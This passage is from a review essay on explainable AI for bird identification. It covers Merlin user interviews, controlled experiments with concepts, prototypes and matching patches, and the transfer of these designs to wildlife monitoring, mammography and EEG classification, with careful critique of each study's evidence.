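After seeing the mock-ups, participants described several uses for them. Based on the participants the paper lists for each use, 14 wanted to learn to identify birds, seven wanted to judge when to trust the app, four wanted to give it better photographs or recordings, and three wanted to give its developers feedback. Participants raised these uses in conversation, could mention more than one, and didn't have to rank them, so we can't conclude from these counts that learning mattered twice as much as trust.

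One participant explained that birdwatchers usually learn from mentors, and that finding one depends on social connections and privilege. An app that pointed out the right features could teach people without a mentor. Participants realised that the AI might use different features from an expert, but this did not worry them much.

The people who wanted to supply better photographs were already trying to do so. One chose pictures that showed the bird from the side and raised the contrast before uploading them. Another doubted that a heatmap would help, asking, "Does it make you take a different photo?" The three who wanted to help developers all had a strong background in AI. One of them imagined tapping a highlighted piece of tree to report that it was not part of the bird.

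Kim and colleagues suspect that people want to learn from Merlin because it is better at identifying birds than most of them are. People would have little to learn from a system that automates something easy, such as recognising a face. The wish to learn may therefore be common among users of expert systems and rare elsewhere.

### Judgements of the four forms

Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them intuitive, and one worked out Merlin's mistake from the marsh wren heatmap, which did not highlight the areas that distinguish wrens, such as the white eyebrow that a house wren lacks. But ten found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, and a common complaint was that they just highlighted the bird. Others said a heatmap does not explain why a region matters.

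Similar examples were easy to understand, but many participants thought they added little. Merlin already provides reference photographs of the species it suggests, and some people preferred those because they were better quality. Users also had to guess which features the AI had relied on, so the examples did little to help them learn or take better pictures.

Most participants liked the concepts because birdwatchers also identify birds by their parts and teach one another that way. A user could also reject an answer if the explanation listed red feathers and the bird had none. But several participants found the concepts too general. The mock-ups used phrases such as "long beak" and "white body", while birdwatchers talk about the rump, the cap or the bars on a wing. The numbers put some participants off, and one asked whether 1.7 was good.

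Fourteen participants chose prototypes as their favourite. Like concepts, prototypes divide the bird into parts, but they also mark each part with a box on the user's own photograph and require no vocabulary. Eleven of the 14 had also said they wanted to learn from explanations. The main complaints were that the boxes cluttered the screen and that some prototypes showed unhelpful parts, such as feet, which differ in very few species. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two favoured forms, so that users could tap a box on their photograph to see the matching prototype with a short description, such as white stripes across the folded wing. Birdwatchers would help select the prototypes.

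A working system might be less popular than the mock-ups. Hesse and colleagues found that only about half of the patches that ProtoPNet matched with a prototype touched the same part of the bird, and one Merlin user said that poor matches would make them more sceptical of the answer. Nobody in the interviews had to identify new birds with and without the explanations, so the preference for prototypes is not evidence that prototypes make people more accurate. In the food and fraud experiments, people's preferences were a poor guide to how well they performed.

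Some participants were also wary of explanations. One feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would make learners remember the wrong thing. Another thought explanations might encourage users to "double down on the incorrect identification" and then pass the error back to the app in the data they contributed. Two who knew about explanation methods asked whether Merlin would actually use the concepts to identify a bird or whether a separate program would produce the list of concepts afterwards.

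### How users decide what to accept

*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate analysis of trust from the same interviews. Most participants thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten, and many knew and respected the Cornell lab. Participants still checked individual answers when they could. They were more willing to believe the app when it named a common local species than a rare one, and they took more care with small brown birds, which even experts find difficult. Some compared the markings with reference photographs, looked for a bird that Merlin had identified by sound, or asked other birdwatchers. Four disregarded answers they could not confirm.

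A single trust rating would hide the difference between trusting an app and accepting a particular answer. Kim and colleagues also argue that a rating measures trust only if the person has something to lose. They would say that a laboratory experiment without incentives or risks measures confidence instead.

Merlin's users had something to lose when the app failed, though usually not much. Eight said they lost nothing material, but 11, including some of those eight, felt disappointed or frustrated. Two mentioned that people could report false sightings and so harm science or conservation.

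To raise the stakes, the researchers asked participants whether they would recommend Merlin to a vet who needed to identify a sick bird to choose a treatment. Some would try it and check the result elsewhere. Others doubted that it would work, because sick birds are often young and probably look different from the photographs in its training data. In another scenario, participants could win or lose money on a game show by identifying birds. Several would use Merlin if they had to recognise a sound or answer within seconds, but some preferred a field guide or other birdwatchers if they had more time. All the participants used Merlin whenever they could in ordinary life, so a study of their normal use would not have predicted these answers.

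Three participants who knew little about birds said they could not tell whether the app was right. One said it had been perfect as far as they knew, but they did not know enough to notice a mistake. Two of the three were among the seven who wanted explanations to help them judge the app's answers. A list of concepts would give them something to check, since anyone can see whether a bird has red feathers. But they would still not know whether red feathers are good evidence for that species, and Hullman and colleagues argue that people need such knowledge to tell a sensible explanation from a foolish one.

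The two papers describe the same 20 people, so they do not independently confirm each other. All 20 were active Merlin users, and people who had tried it and given up might have wanted something quite different.

### A design project in Delft

Learning was also prominent in a master's project at Delft University of Technology, *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models* (Zeng, 2021). Zeng wanted to design a website where people would label the image regions that had influenced a bird classifier, and needed to give them a reason to take part. Of the 49 respondents to an online survey, 36 answered questions about identification apps. Two thirds of the beginners in this group used the apps as their main tool for learning to identify birds, compared with 29% of intermediate birdwatchers and none of the more advanced ones.

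Zeng then showed three mock-ups to six birdwatchers. One marked and described a bird's distinctive features, another compared two possible species, and the third showed many sample photographs. Participants ranked three goals: learning about birds, knowing whether the answer was right, and knowing how the system had reached it. By Zeng's count, three of the five beginners and intermediates valued learning most. The other two expected learning to follow from the other goals. The one advanced birdwatcher had little to learn from the mock-ups and cared mainly about accuracy.

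This count is not entirely clear, because Zeng quotes two of the three "learners" as saying they cared more about knowing which bird it was. The ranking question also confused people because the goals depend on one another. For example, someone who wants to learn from an answer has to know whether it is right. The project supports the Merlin finding that users care little about how the system works for its own sake, but it is weak evidence that they would put learning ahead of a correct answer.

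Sixteen people took part in a small test of whether labelling helps people learn. They identified ten photographs of American and lesser goldfinches, labelled marked parts of other photographs, and then identified ten more. Their average score rose from 6.63 to 7.56, but not significantly (p = 0.15), and their confidence fell slightly. The test had no comparison group, so even a clear improvement could have come from practice.

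### Goals that laboratory studies leave out

Kim and colleagues contrast their interviews with laboratory experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which typically give workers on Mechanical Turk a simple choice. In these experiments, researchers decide beforehand how participants should use an explanation, usually to accept or reject the AI's answer. The experiments therefore measure only one of the four uses that Merlin's users described, judging when to trust the app. The table lists a possible measure for each use.

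| Intended use | Merlin users who mentioned it | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to identify birds | 14 | Accuracy on new birds without the app |
| Judging when to trust the app | 7 | How often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones |
| Supplying better photographs or recordings | 4 | The app's accuracy on the user's next attempt |
| Giving feedback to developers | 3 | The model's accuracy after corrections |

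An explanation could succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. If a heatmap shows that the app relied on a branch in front of the bird's head, a user in the field could move and take a clearer picture. An experiment with a fixed set of photographs would not measure this benefit. An experiment that leaves the AI on throughout would not show whether people had learned to identify birds without it. Researchers had already tested whether explanations can teach people to distinguish birds, but Kim and colleagues note that those experiments did not establish that anyone wanted to learn this way.

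### Doubtful records in eBird

Some mistakes affect more than the person who makes them, because many birdwatchers send their sightings to eBird, another Cornell project. Scientists and conservationists use eBird's data, and volunteers review the unusual reports. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* describes a surge of doubtful records from people who relied on Merlin's Sound ID, a feature that Cornell launched in 2021. Tim Carney, a reviewer in Maryland, might ask for more evidence about up to 50 reports of uncommon species in a typical migration season, but he says his workload has since grown dramatically. Some errors are obvious, such as a South American jay reported in a Michigan backyard.

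Confusion between native species is harder to spot. The Philadelphia vireo is uncommon in much of North America and sounds much like the more common red-eyed vireo. Suppose an app picks up 20 red-eyed vireos for every Philadelphia vireo and misidentifies one red-eyed vireo in 20 as the rarer bird. Even if it recognised every real Philadelphia vireo, half of its Philadelphia reports would be wrong, so a reviewer would see many mistakes even though most users would rarely notice one.

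Audubon attributes many of Merlin's errors to the way it analyses sound in three-second intervals. The two vireos' songs differ in rhythm, which may take longer than three seconds to become clear. Merlin also often mistakes a mockingbird for the species it is imitating.

One Merlin user wanted an explanation that marked the matching part of a recording, which would help reviewers find the evidence. Carney already asks people who submit longer recordings to note when the bird calls. But three seconds of a red-eyed vireo may sound just like a Philadelphia vireo, so the marked section could make a wrong answer more convincing. The user would also need to know that the app had not used the rhythm of the whole song.

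Cornell does not yet know whether Merlin has made eBird's data worse. Drew Weber, who manages the Merlin project, thinks birdwatchers probably overlooked many Philadelphia vireos in the past. If so, some of the additional reports correct an old bias. Merlin also detects high-pitched species that people with hearing loss miss. Cornell advises users to look for the bird as well and to attach their recordings, which reviewers can check and which help train the app.

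### Animal or background?

Ecologists who use AI to monitor wildlife need to know whether a model will still work in another place or season. A model may recognise an animal by its usual surroundings and fail when those change. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a classifier could distinguish groups of birds by the background habitat, and another in which models for wildlife cameras became much less accurate in new regions. Average accuracy may not reveal such shortcuts, which can distort estimates of how many animals there are and where they live. Bent and colleagues therefore want ecologists to make explanations a standard part of checking a model.

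Several of the same researchers had already tried this on a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) used three methods to highlight influential regions in 76 test images. On average, between 49% and 68% of the highlighted area was inside the boxes that marked the seals, depending on the method. When the researchers masked a seal, the model missed it in 97% of cases, compared with 21% when they blurred it.

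Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the outline of the seal rather than its surroundings. Their test shows that the model needs to see the seal, but the ice around it could still contribute to the detection. To rule that out, they would have to keep the seal and change the background, as Koh and colleagues did with birds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that masked images are unlike real photographs.

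The explanations also helped in studying mistakes. The model sometimes took patches of black ice for seals, and the heatmaps showed that it was responding to the ice itself. This helped rule out other causes, such as something nearby in the picture, although an ecologist could have learned from the false detections alone that black ice was a problem. The researchers suggest adding more images of black ice to the training data. They did not test whether heatmaps help ecologists find faults faster or make better decisions about when to rely on the model's output.

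A birdwatcher usually wants to understand one answer, but an ecologist may need to know how a model behaves across thousands of images. Bent and colleagues recommend combining heatmaps from many images and comparing them between habitats, seasons and lighting conditions. They also warn that a heatmap may look biologically sensible without showing what the model used. Merlin's users liked explanations that resembled their own reasoning, but an ecologist checking a model may find a heatmap that highlights shadows or water more useful, because it can expose a fault before anyone relies on the results.

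## Whether explanations help people classify birds

Merlin's users said which explanations they liked, but only controlled experiments can measure whether explanations help people identify birds. Bogani and colleagues ran a large experiment with bird photographs and used nearly the same design for emails, so their results also provide evidence on whether a benefit found with birds extends to other tasks.

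In the email study, 363 people judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the bird study, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Both groups came from Prolific, an online service that recruits paid research participants.

### One design, two tasks

Each participant classified ten items, five from each class, and got no feedback. An unaided group saw only the email or photograph. A label-only group also saw a concept bottleneck model's answer. A fixed-concept group saw the answer and six boxes, one per concept, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. An editable-concept group could also click a box to switch its concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The model classified eight of the ten items correctly, so anyone who accepted every answer would score 80%.

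| Group | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three groups with AI support did significantly better than the unaided group. On sparrows, only the two concept groups did; the label-only group did not. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are more likely to help when people find the task difficult and can easily recognise the concepts. The sparrows were unfamiliar and their concepts were clear, whereas most people know what a suspicious email looks like but may disagree about whether its tone is "operational".

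The figures support this conclusion only weakly. The label alone raised accuracy by five percentage points on emails and six on sparrows, but only the email result was statistically significant, because the estimate for sparrows was less precise. Adding concepts raised accuracy by about two more points on emails and three or four on sparrows, and neither increase was significant. Bogani and colleagues analysed the two tasks separately, so they did not test whether concepts helped more with birds. The tasks also differed in both familiarity and the clarity of the concepts. To separate these effects, researchers would need an unfamiliar task with vague concepts or a familiar task with clear ones.

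Concepts helped people catch the AI's errors on emails, the task where the concepts were hardest to judge. When the model was wrong about an email, the fixed-concept group was right 68% of the time and the label-only group 55%, a significant difference. With sparrows, concepts helped people accept the model's correct answers instead. When the model was right, the fixed-concept group classified 90% of the birds correctly, compared with 85% for the label-only group and 74% for the unaided group.

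When the model was wrong about a sparrow, the editable-concept group was right 60% of the time. Based on the published averages, the rates were about 69% for the unaided group, 55% for the label-only group and 50% for the fixed-concept group. Each person saw only two such birds, and none of the differences was significant, but there is no sign here that a fixed list of concepts helps people avoid the AI's mistakes about birds.

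Everyone in the bird study saw three example photographs of each species before starting, but only the concept groups also read definitions of the six features and learned which sparrow each one indicated. For instance, a striped chest indicates a Savannah sparrow. This lesson would help even someone without AI. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers would have had to give the same lesson to the unaided and label-only groups.

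### The effect of correcting concepts

In the bird study, participants used the editable boxes to change 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%, respectively. On sparrow trials in which people changed at least one concept, they classified 88% of the birds correctly, compared with 79% when they changed none. On emails, accuracy was 82% with changes and 83% without.

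These comparisons are hard to interpret because participants decided for themselves whether to edit. About a third never did (30 of 86 in the sparrow group and 31 of 87 in the email group). Excluding the non-editors raises the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, and the difference from the label-only group's 79% is then barely significant (p = 0.049). The 30 non-editors must therefore have scored about 77%. Editing may help, or careful people may be more likely to edit and would have done better anyway. The label-only group must also have included some careless people, but there was no way to identify and remove them.

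Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors did not bring a comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary figures weaken this argument, because they show an improvement in both studies, though a larger one for birds. In the email study, the editable-concept group's odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 1.65 times the unaided group's with everyone included, and 2.04 times without the non-editors. In the bird study, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. A cleaner test would pick half of the participants at random and require them to check every concept before answering.

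Correcting the concepts could also improve accuracy more in the bird study than in the email study, regardless of how clearly people could see the concepts. The sparrow model classified 81.4% of its 59 test photographs correctly using the concepts it had detected itself, and all of them when the researchers gave its final step the true concepts. Correcting every concept could therefore have fixed every mistake. The email model classified 92.3% of its test messages correctly with its own concepts and 93% with the true ones, so perfect corrections would have made almost no difference.

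The experiment used a hand-picked sample of emails, and corrections may have fixed some of the errors in it. Even so, editing may have failed with emails because the six concepts contain too little information about fraud, not because people struggle to recognise time pressure in a message.

The opportunity to edit had little effect on attitudes. In the bird study, the editable-concept group was more confident than the unaided group, with a median of 4 compared with 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the email study, the groups did not differ in confidence. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly in either study, but people who had edited at least one concept agreed less strongly than the label-only group did that the system could outperform a human novice, presumably because they had noticed mistakes that the label-only group could not see.

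### How the bird task was simplified

Participants in the bird study had an easier task than birdwatchers, who often have a poor view of the bird and must consider many species. The participants had a clear view and chose between two sparrows that they knew were equally likely. Bogani and colleagues began with the concepts on which the two sparrows differ and dropped those that seemed subjective, such as the main colour of the body. They kept only photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible, and checked the labels by hand. The final pool contained 20 photographs.

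This avoided the mismatches between CUB's species-level labels and individual photographs, and it suits a test of whether people can use good concepts. But an identification app has to handle photographs taken from behind. It would also need far more than six concepts to cover 200 species, and Bogani and colleagues expect people would find a longer list harder to use.

During the clean-up, the researchers reworded some concepts to make them easier to understand, but this changed the meaning of two of them. The model had learned to detect a brown crown, but participants saw "crested head", defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. The researchers also replaced the colour of the nape with the colour of the eyebrow. A participant who looked carefully at the photograph could therefore correct the model about a feature it had never learned to detect.

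The researchers simplified the emails too. They removed the sender's address, because a suspicious address would have let people recognise a fraud without using the concepts, and replaced the names of people and companies with placeholders. They say they wanted to evaluate the model rather than simulate realistic email work. The familiar task therefore lacked one of the most useful cues people have when reading their own messages.

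The studies also differed in how closely participants paid attention. The researchers excluded 38% of participants in the bird study but only 9% in the email study, mostly because they failed checks that they were reading the instructions. Of the 196 people who failed in the bird study, 130 were in the unaided group, where about three fifths of participants failed. Bogani and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar birds may have bored people, and that participants with no AI output on the screen were not used to looking for text there.

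Those who remained in the unaided group may have been unusually attentive. If so, their 73% is too high a baseline, and AI support helps more than the study suggests. Towards the end, the researchers stopped assigning people at random and put them in the groups that had too few participants, but the results were the same for the first 400 participants, who were all assigned at random. Birdwatchers who open an app to identify a bird they have just seen would probably pay more attention than people earning £1.30 for the task, even with a £5 bonus for the most accurate.

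### Matching patches on birds and everyday objects

An earlier experiment also compared birds with a more familiar task. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two image classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Each classifier finds the 50 training images most similar to a photograph, re-ranks them by how closely five small patches match, and chooses the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of these images, with boxes around the matching patches.

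The researchers tested the explanations on CUB and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them familiar objects and animals. About 60 people saw each form of explanation in each task. Each person looked at a photograph, the AI's answer and its confidence, and said whether the answer was right. For CUB, they first saw six photographs of the species the AI had named, so they did not need to know the bird already. For ImageNet, they saw three photographs and a one-sentence description of the class. The AI was right in half the cases.

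The boxes helped people classify birds more accurately. Accuracy was 67.6% with EMD-Corr's explanations and 64.1% when the researchers hid the boxes. For CHM-Corr, it was 69.7% with boxes and 65.7% without. The rest of the explanation stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the boxes. People who had no explanation were right 65.5% of the time. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people with no explanation did best, at 81.6%.

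Nguyen and colleagues suggest that explanations can hurt accuracy when people already know the classes well. They also note that their comparison is weakened because the people without explanations judged a different classifier, on different images and with different mistakes. Those mistakes may have been easier to spot. In an earlier study that used one classifier throughout, similar images helped people with ImageNet. The evidence that boxes help with birds is therefore stronger than the evidence that explanations harm judgements about familiar objects.

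The share of AI answers that are right matters as much here as in the fraud experiments, so the table shows the bird results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. The figures for similar images when the AI was right and for EMD-Corr when it was wrong are calculated from the published averages. The last column gives an estimate of how often people would be correct if they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 85% of the time, which is close to the classifiers' actual accuracy on CUB.

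| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct in the experiment | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Estimate if the AI is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 89.9% | 41.2% | 83% |
| Similar images | 64.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 87% |
| Matching patches (EMD-Corr) | 67.6% | 84.9% | 50.3% | 80% |
| Matching patches (CHM-Corr) | 69.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% | 81% |

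The order reverses because matching patches made people more willing to reject the AI's answer, which helps when half of the answers are wrong but does more harm than good when most are right. On these figures, people would do better with CHM-Corr's explanations than with none only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time. At an error rate of 15%, the explanations would be worth having only if accepting a wrong answer were at least 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a rare bird, because a false record misleads other people, but it is much less likely for a garden sparrow. These estimates assume that people would not adapt to a more reliable AI, though they probably would to some extent.

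Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some of the scepticism came from patches that looked unhelpful, since the boxes sometimes marked the background. Plain similar images made people more inclined to accept the AI's answer. These images resemble the photograph by design, whether or not the AI has named the right species, and people who saw them caught only a third of its mistakes.

The researchers also tested a more practical arrangement, in which the system accepts the AI's confident answers automatically and people judge only the rest. For ImageNet, this raised average accuracy from 85.8% for the AI alone to 87.9%. For birds, it rose from 86.78% to 86.80%. The best combination for birds was the one without explanations, at 87.5%, compared with 86.3% for CHM-Corr. The boxes had raised accuracy by four points in the balanced experiment, but they did not make the combined system more accurate.

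### Teaching people to recognise birds

In all of these experiments, people could still see the AI's answer when they made their decision. Many Merlin users wanted to learn from explanations, and measuring whether they do would require testing them without the AI.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, developed a method that shows why a network named one species and not another. It takes a photograph of each species and looks for a small region of the first that, if it looked like a region of the second, would push the network towards the second species. If a crested auklet had the beak of a red-faced cormorant, for example, the network would be more inclined to call it a cormorant. The method makes the replacement inside the network:

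f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here I is the photograph to explain and I′ is the photograph of the other species. The function f turns each photograph into a grid of 49 cells, with 512 numbers in each. P rearranges the cells of I′ and can move any cell to any position in the grid. The vector a has a 1 for each cell that the method replaces and a 0 for each that it keeps, and ∘ is cell-by-cell multiplication. I* is the resulting mixture, which exists only as numbers in the network.

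The method tries all 2,401 (49 × 49) ways to replace a single cell, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the other species, and repeats the search until the network's prediction changes. This took an average of 5.3 replacements when the two species had similar attributes and 7.4 when the researchers picked the other species at random.

To test whether these explanations help people learn to classify birds, Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs of two species, called Alpha and Bravo, and then classified five more from memory. After a mistake in practice, some students were told only that they were wrong. Others also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap or the regions in the two birds that the new method had identified. Average test accuracy was 71.1% with no explanation, 74.3% with the heatmap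 and 78.8% with the paired regions.

The order is encouraging, but the differences may be due to chance. Goyal and colleagues report that the new method's advantage over no explanation was significant at the 87% confidence level, below the 95% that researchers usually require. Its advantage over the heatmap was significant at only the 51% level, and they say this comparison needs further study. They also tested nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, who scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with them. This gain is larger, but it rests on at most 225 test answers.

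Sessions averaged less than four minutes, so the test measured what people remembered almost immediately after learning it. Someone who can tell Alpha from Bravo after nine photographs may not recognise either bird in a field the next weekend. The students saw an explanation only after making a mistake, so those who learned fastest saw the fewest explanations.

The image regions a network relies on may also be poor material for teaching people. The regions that Goyal and colleagues' method picked were on the bird 97% of the time, but they marked the same body part in both birds in only 20% of cases. In one example, the method swapped a bird's head for the other bird's long legs, which would teach a beginner nothing about either bird. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they replaced the five patches that CHM-Corr had chosen with five standard parts of the bird, such as the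 beak and the tail. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, so CHM-Corr classified birds more accurately with its own patches, which did not always cover the bird, than with the parts a field guide would point to.

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, start from the person who receives the explanation. Their system describes a bird in a few short statements, such as the colour of its throat, and trains itself to choose statements from which a listener can work out the classifier's answer. It ranks possible explanations by a score with two parts:

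score = fidelity(u, x) + α × P(ŷ | u)

The explanation is u, the photograph is x and the classifier's answer is ŷ. Fidelity measures how many of the explanation's statements are correct for that photograph. P(ŷ | u) is the probability that a listener who has only the explanation names the same species as the classifier, and α sets the weight given to this probability. If two sparrow species both have a white throat but only one has a striped chest, "white throat" is accurate for both, but only "striped chest" helps the listener choose between them.

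With α at zero, a simulated listener who received six statements correctly identified the classifier's choice among the 200 species 13.5% of the time. This rose to 52.8% when the system also took the listener into account. The system could also adapt to different audiences. One version described only the head, colours and patterns, leaving out the bill, tail and shape, which many people find hard to judge.

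In one study, 40 people chose among five species after reading only the statements. They did better with the explanations designed for a listener, especially the version limited to head, colours and patterns. Teneggi and colleagues had picked species that the simulated listeners found easy, so the result may not extend to harder ones. The study also doesn't show that people learned anything, and its task is closer to forward simulation than to teaching. Participants never saw the photographs, so they didn't have to find a striped chest on a real bird, and nobody tested them afterwards without the statements.

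Teneggi and colleagues checked the statements against labels for the bird, and left for future work a check against the features that the classifier had used. The statements may therefore help a beginner recognise the species without explaining why the classifier chose it.

### Studies with bird experts

Another practical advantage of bird photographs is that experts on them are fairly easy to find. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) tested their explanation method, CoReX, on several kinds of image, including slides of cancerous tissue. They chose birds for the study with human experts because they expected ornithologists and birdwatchers to be easier to recruit than specialists in fields such as medicine.

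CoReX looks for concepts inside a network and then learns rules about how they are arranged. Its explanations combine a heatmap with a sentence stating, for instance, that an image shows a teapot and not a vase because there is a spout to the right of a handle. Three people with training or experience in identifying birds and one professional bird photographer ranked this combination and an official description of the species as more useful than either the heatmap or the sentence alone.

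The experts agreed more about sparrows than about blackbirds. Finzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the rankings match no better than chance. It was 0.70 for sparrows, which they call moderate, and 0.18 for blackbirds. The preference for combined explanations is therefore better supported for sparrows, though even that result comes from four people.

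Nobody measured whether the experts made better decisions. Their high ranking of the official description also suggests that they were judging how well each item described a bird. A species description contains no information about the network, so it cannot show whether the network used the right features.

The participants were real experts, but both the classification task and the measure of success were proxies. The network had to separate Brewer's and vesper sparrows, as one class, from fox and song sparrows, as another. Birders don't do this task, and an expert would want to know which of the four species a bird was.

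Researchers can still learn something about experts from experiments with lay people. If lay people cannot tell what a box on a photograph refers to, an expert may be confused by it too, and testing lay people on Prolific is cheaper than recruiting experts. Such experiments can also show whether a display makes people accept or reject more of the AI's answers, which is worth checking in any group before the display goes into use. They cannot establish whether experts would benefit, or by how much.

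Explanations could help experts either more or less than they help beginners. Experts already know much of what a concept list contains, so they have less to gain from it. Part of the benefit in the sparrow experiment may have come from learning which features mattered, which an experienced birder would already know. But an expert can also recognise a bad reason, for instance when the AI relies on a white throat that the other candidate species also has.

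Lay people are fairly expert at recognising everyday objects, and Nguyen and colleagues found no benefit from marking the matching patches for those objects. This suggests that the benefit on birds might shrink as people learn the species, but birds and everyday objects differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A direct test would give beginners and experienced birders the same explanations, with photographs that are difficult for both. The 20 clear photographs in the sparrow experiment would be a poor choice because someone who knows both species would probably get nearly all of them right without help.

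## Whether designs made on birds carry over to expert work

Developers have applied prototype networks and concept bottleneck models to medicine, where trained people read the images and mistakes can harm patients. These applications test Chen and colleagues' argument that radiologists recognise tumours much as ornithologists recognise birds.

### Prototypes for mammograms

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on ProtoPNet, built a prototype network for mammograms (breast x-rays). The new network classifies the edge of a mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards, a warning sign of cancer).

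Barnett and colleagues first trained an unmodified ProtoPNet on mammograms. The model was accurate on the validation images, but it relied on regions with no medical relevance. They call this confounding, meaning that a model bases its answer on the wrong evidence. For example, the density of healthy breast tissue is a clue to a patient's age. A model that relies on such clues may fail in a hospital with different equipment or patients.

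They think a shortage of data made the problem worse. They had 1,136 images from 484 patients and used only the 516 in which the mass had one of the three types of edge. That still left between 125 and 220 images per type, compared with about 60 photographs per species in CUB, so the number of examples per class cannot be the whole explanation. Cropping may also have mattered, because Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to the bird, whereas the mammogram images included some surrounding tissue by design.

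The most important change was to the training. A radiologist marked 30 mammograms to show which parts of a mass's edge identified the type of edge. The loss function then penalised a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or for responding at all to a mass with a different type of edge. Barnett and colleagues also changed how the network scores a match. ProtoPNet uses only the best-matching cell of its grid, while the new network averages the best nine of 196. They suggest this helps because training then adjusts several patches at once.

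Finally, they added a step that converts the three edge scores into a probability of cancer:

z = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − 155) / 100))

If all three scores were zero, the probability would be about 18%. Raising the spiculated score to 10 would increase it to 28%. The researchers trained this step last and separately, so the diagnoses could not influence how the network scored the edges.

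The network classified the type of edge correctly in 83% of 78 test images. Barnett and colleagues compared it with other networks using the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUROC was 0.95 for both the new network and an ordinary network, and 0.91 for the original ProtoPNet, but the margins of error overlap.

The networks differed much more in where their prototypes responded. For the new network, 94% of the pixels with the strongest responses were inside the area of the mass, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet. Within the parts of the edge that the radiologist had marked, the figures were 41% and 24%. The training rewarded this behaviour, so the result shows that the penalty worked, but not that radiologists would find the explanations more useful. Barnett and colleagues left a study with radiologists for later.

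They did think carefully about the biopsy decision. Doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%, so they would recommend one at both 18% and 28%. In the formula above, z has to fall below about −234 before the advice changes. The network's AUROC for cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists who had more information, but neither figure measures how many healthy patients could avoid a biopsy without doctors missing any cancers.

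*FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), a later version, changes the bird design again by allowing prototypes of different sizes, because it treats fine details as the most important evidence about the edge of a mass.

### Clinicians reading brain recordings

A related team did test a prototype network with clinical staff, in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The study used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use them to detect seizures and other harmful patterns. The patterns are ambiguous, and pairs of labellers agreed on average only 52% of the time, so the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

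Their network sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four other named patterns and a class for everything else. Each prototype is a whole recording, not a part of one. Every photograph in CUB belongs to exactly one species, but an EEG can fall between two classes, so the team added 15 prototypes that each belong to two classes to the 30 that belong to one. They also replaced ProtoPNet's similarity formula:

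similarity = 64 × cos θ

The network represents each recording as a list of 1,275 numbers, and θ is the angle between the lists for the new recording and the prototype. The score is 64 if the lists point in the same direction and zero if they are at right angles. With the network's initial weights, a score of 40 for a prototype shared by two classes adds 40 points to each of them and subtracts 40 from each of the other four.

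Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from neurology and dermatology. None was an expert in reading EEGs. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. The AI's screen showed a similar prototype and a bar chart of the probability of each class. Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it. Each person was more accurate with it, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Decisions took an average of 25 seconds without the AI and 32 with it.

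Practice does not explain most of this difference. Five people worked without the AI first and scored an average of 27 points higher with it in the second session. The other three used the AI first and scored 20 points lower without it two weeks later.

The prototypes' contribution is much less clear, because nobody saw the probabilities without a prototype. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the AI's answer alone accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, and the same could be true in the EEG study. One EEG participant wrote that "it is useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the AI was weakest at finding comparable recordings. The study also doesn't show whether the clinicians did better with the AI than the AI would have done alone.

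All seven survey respondents felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the session with the AI, but their scores offer little support for this. When working without the AI, people who had already used it averaged 49%, compared with 46% for those who had not, and the 49% comes from only three people.

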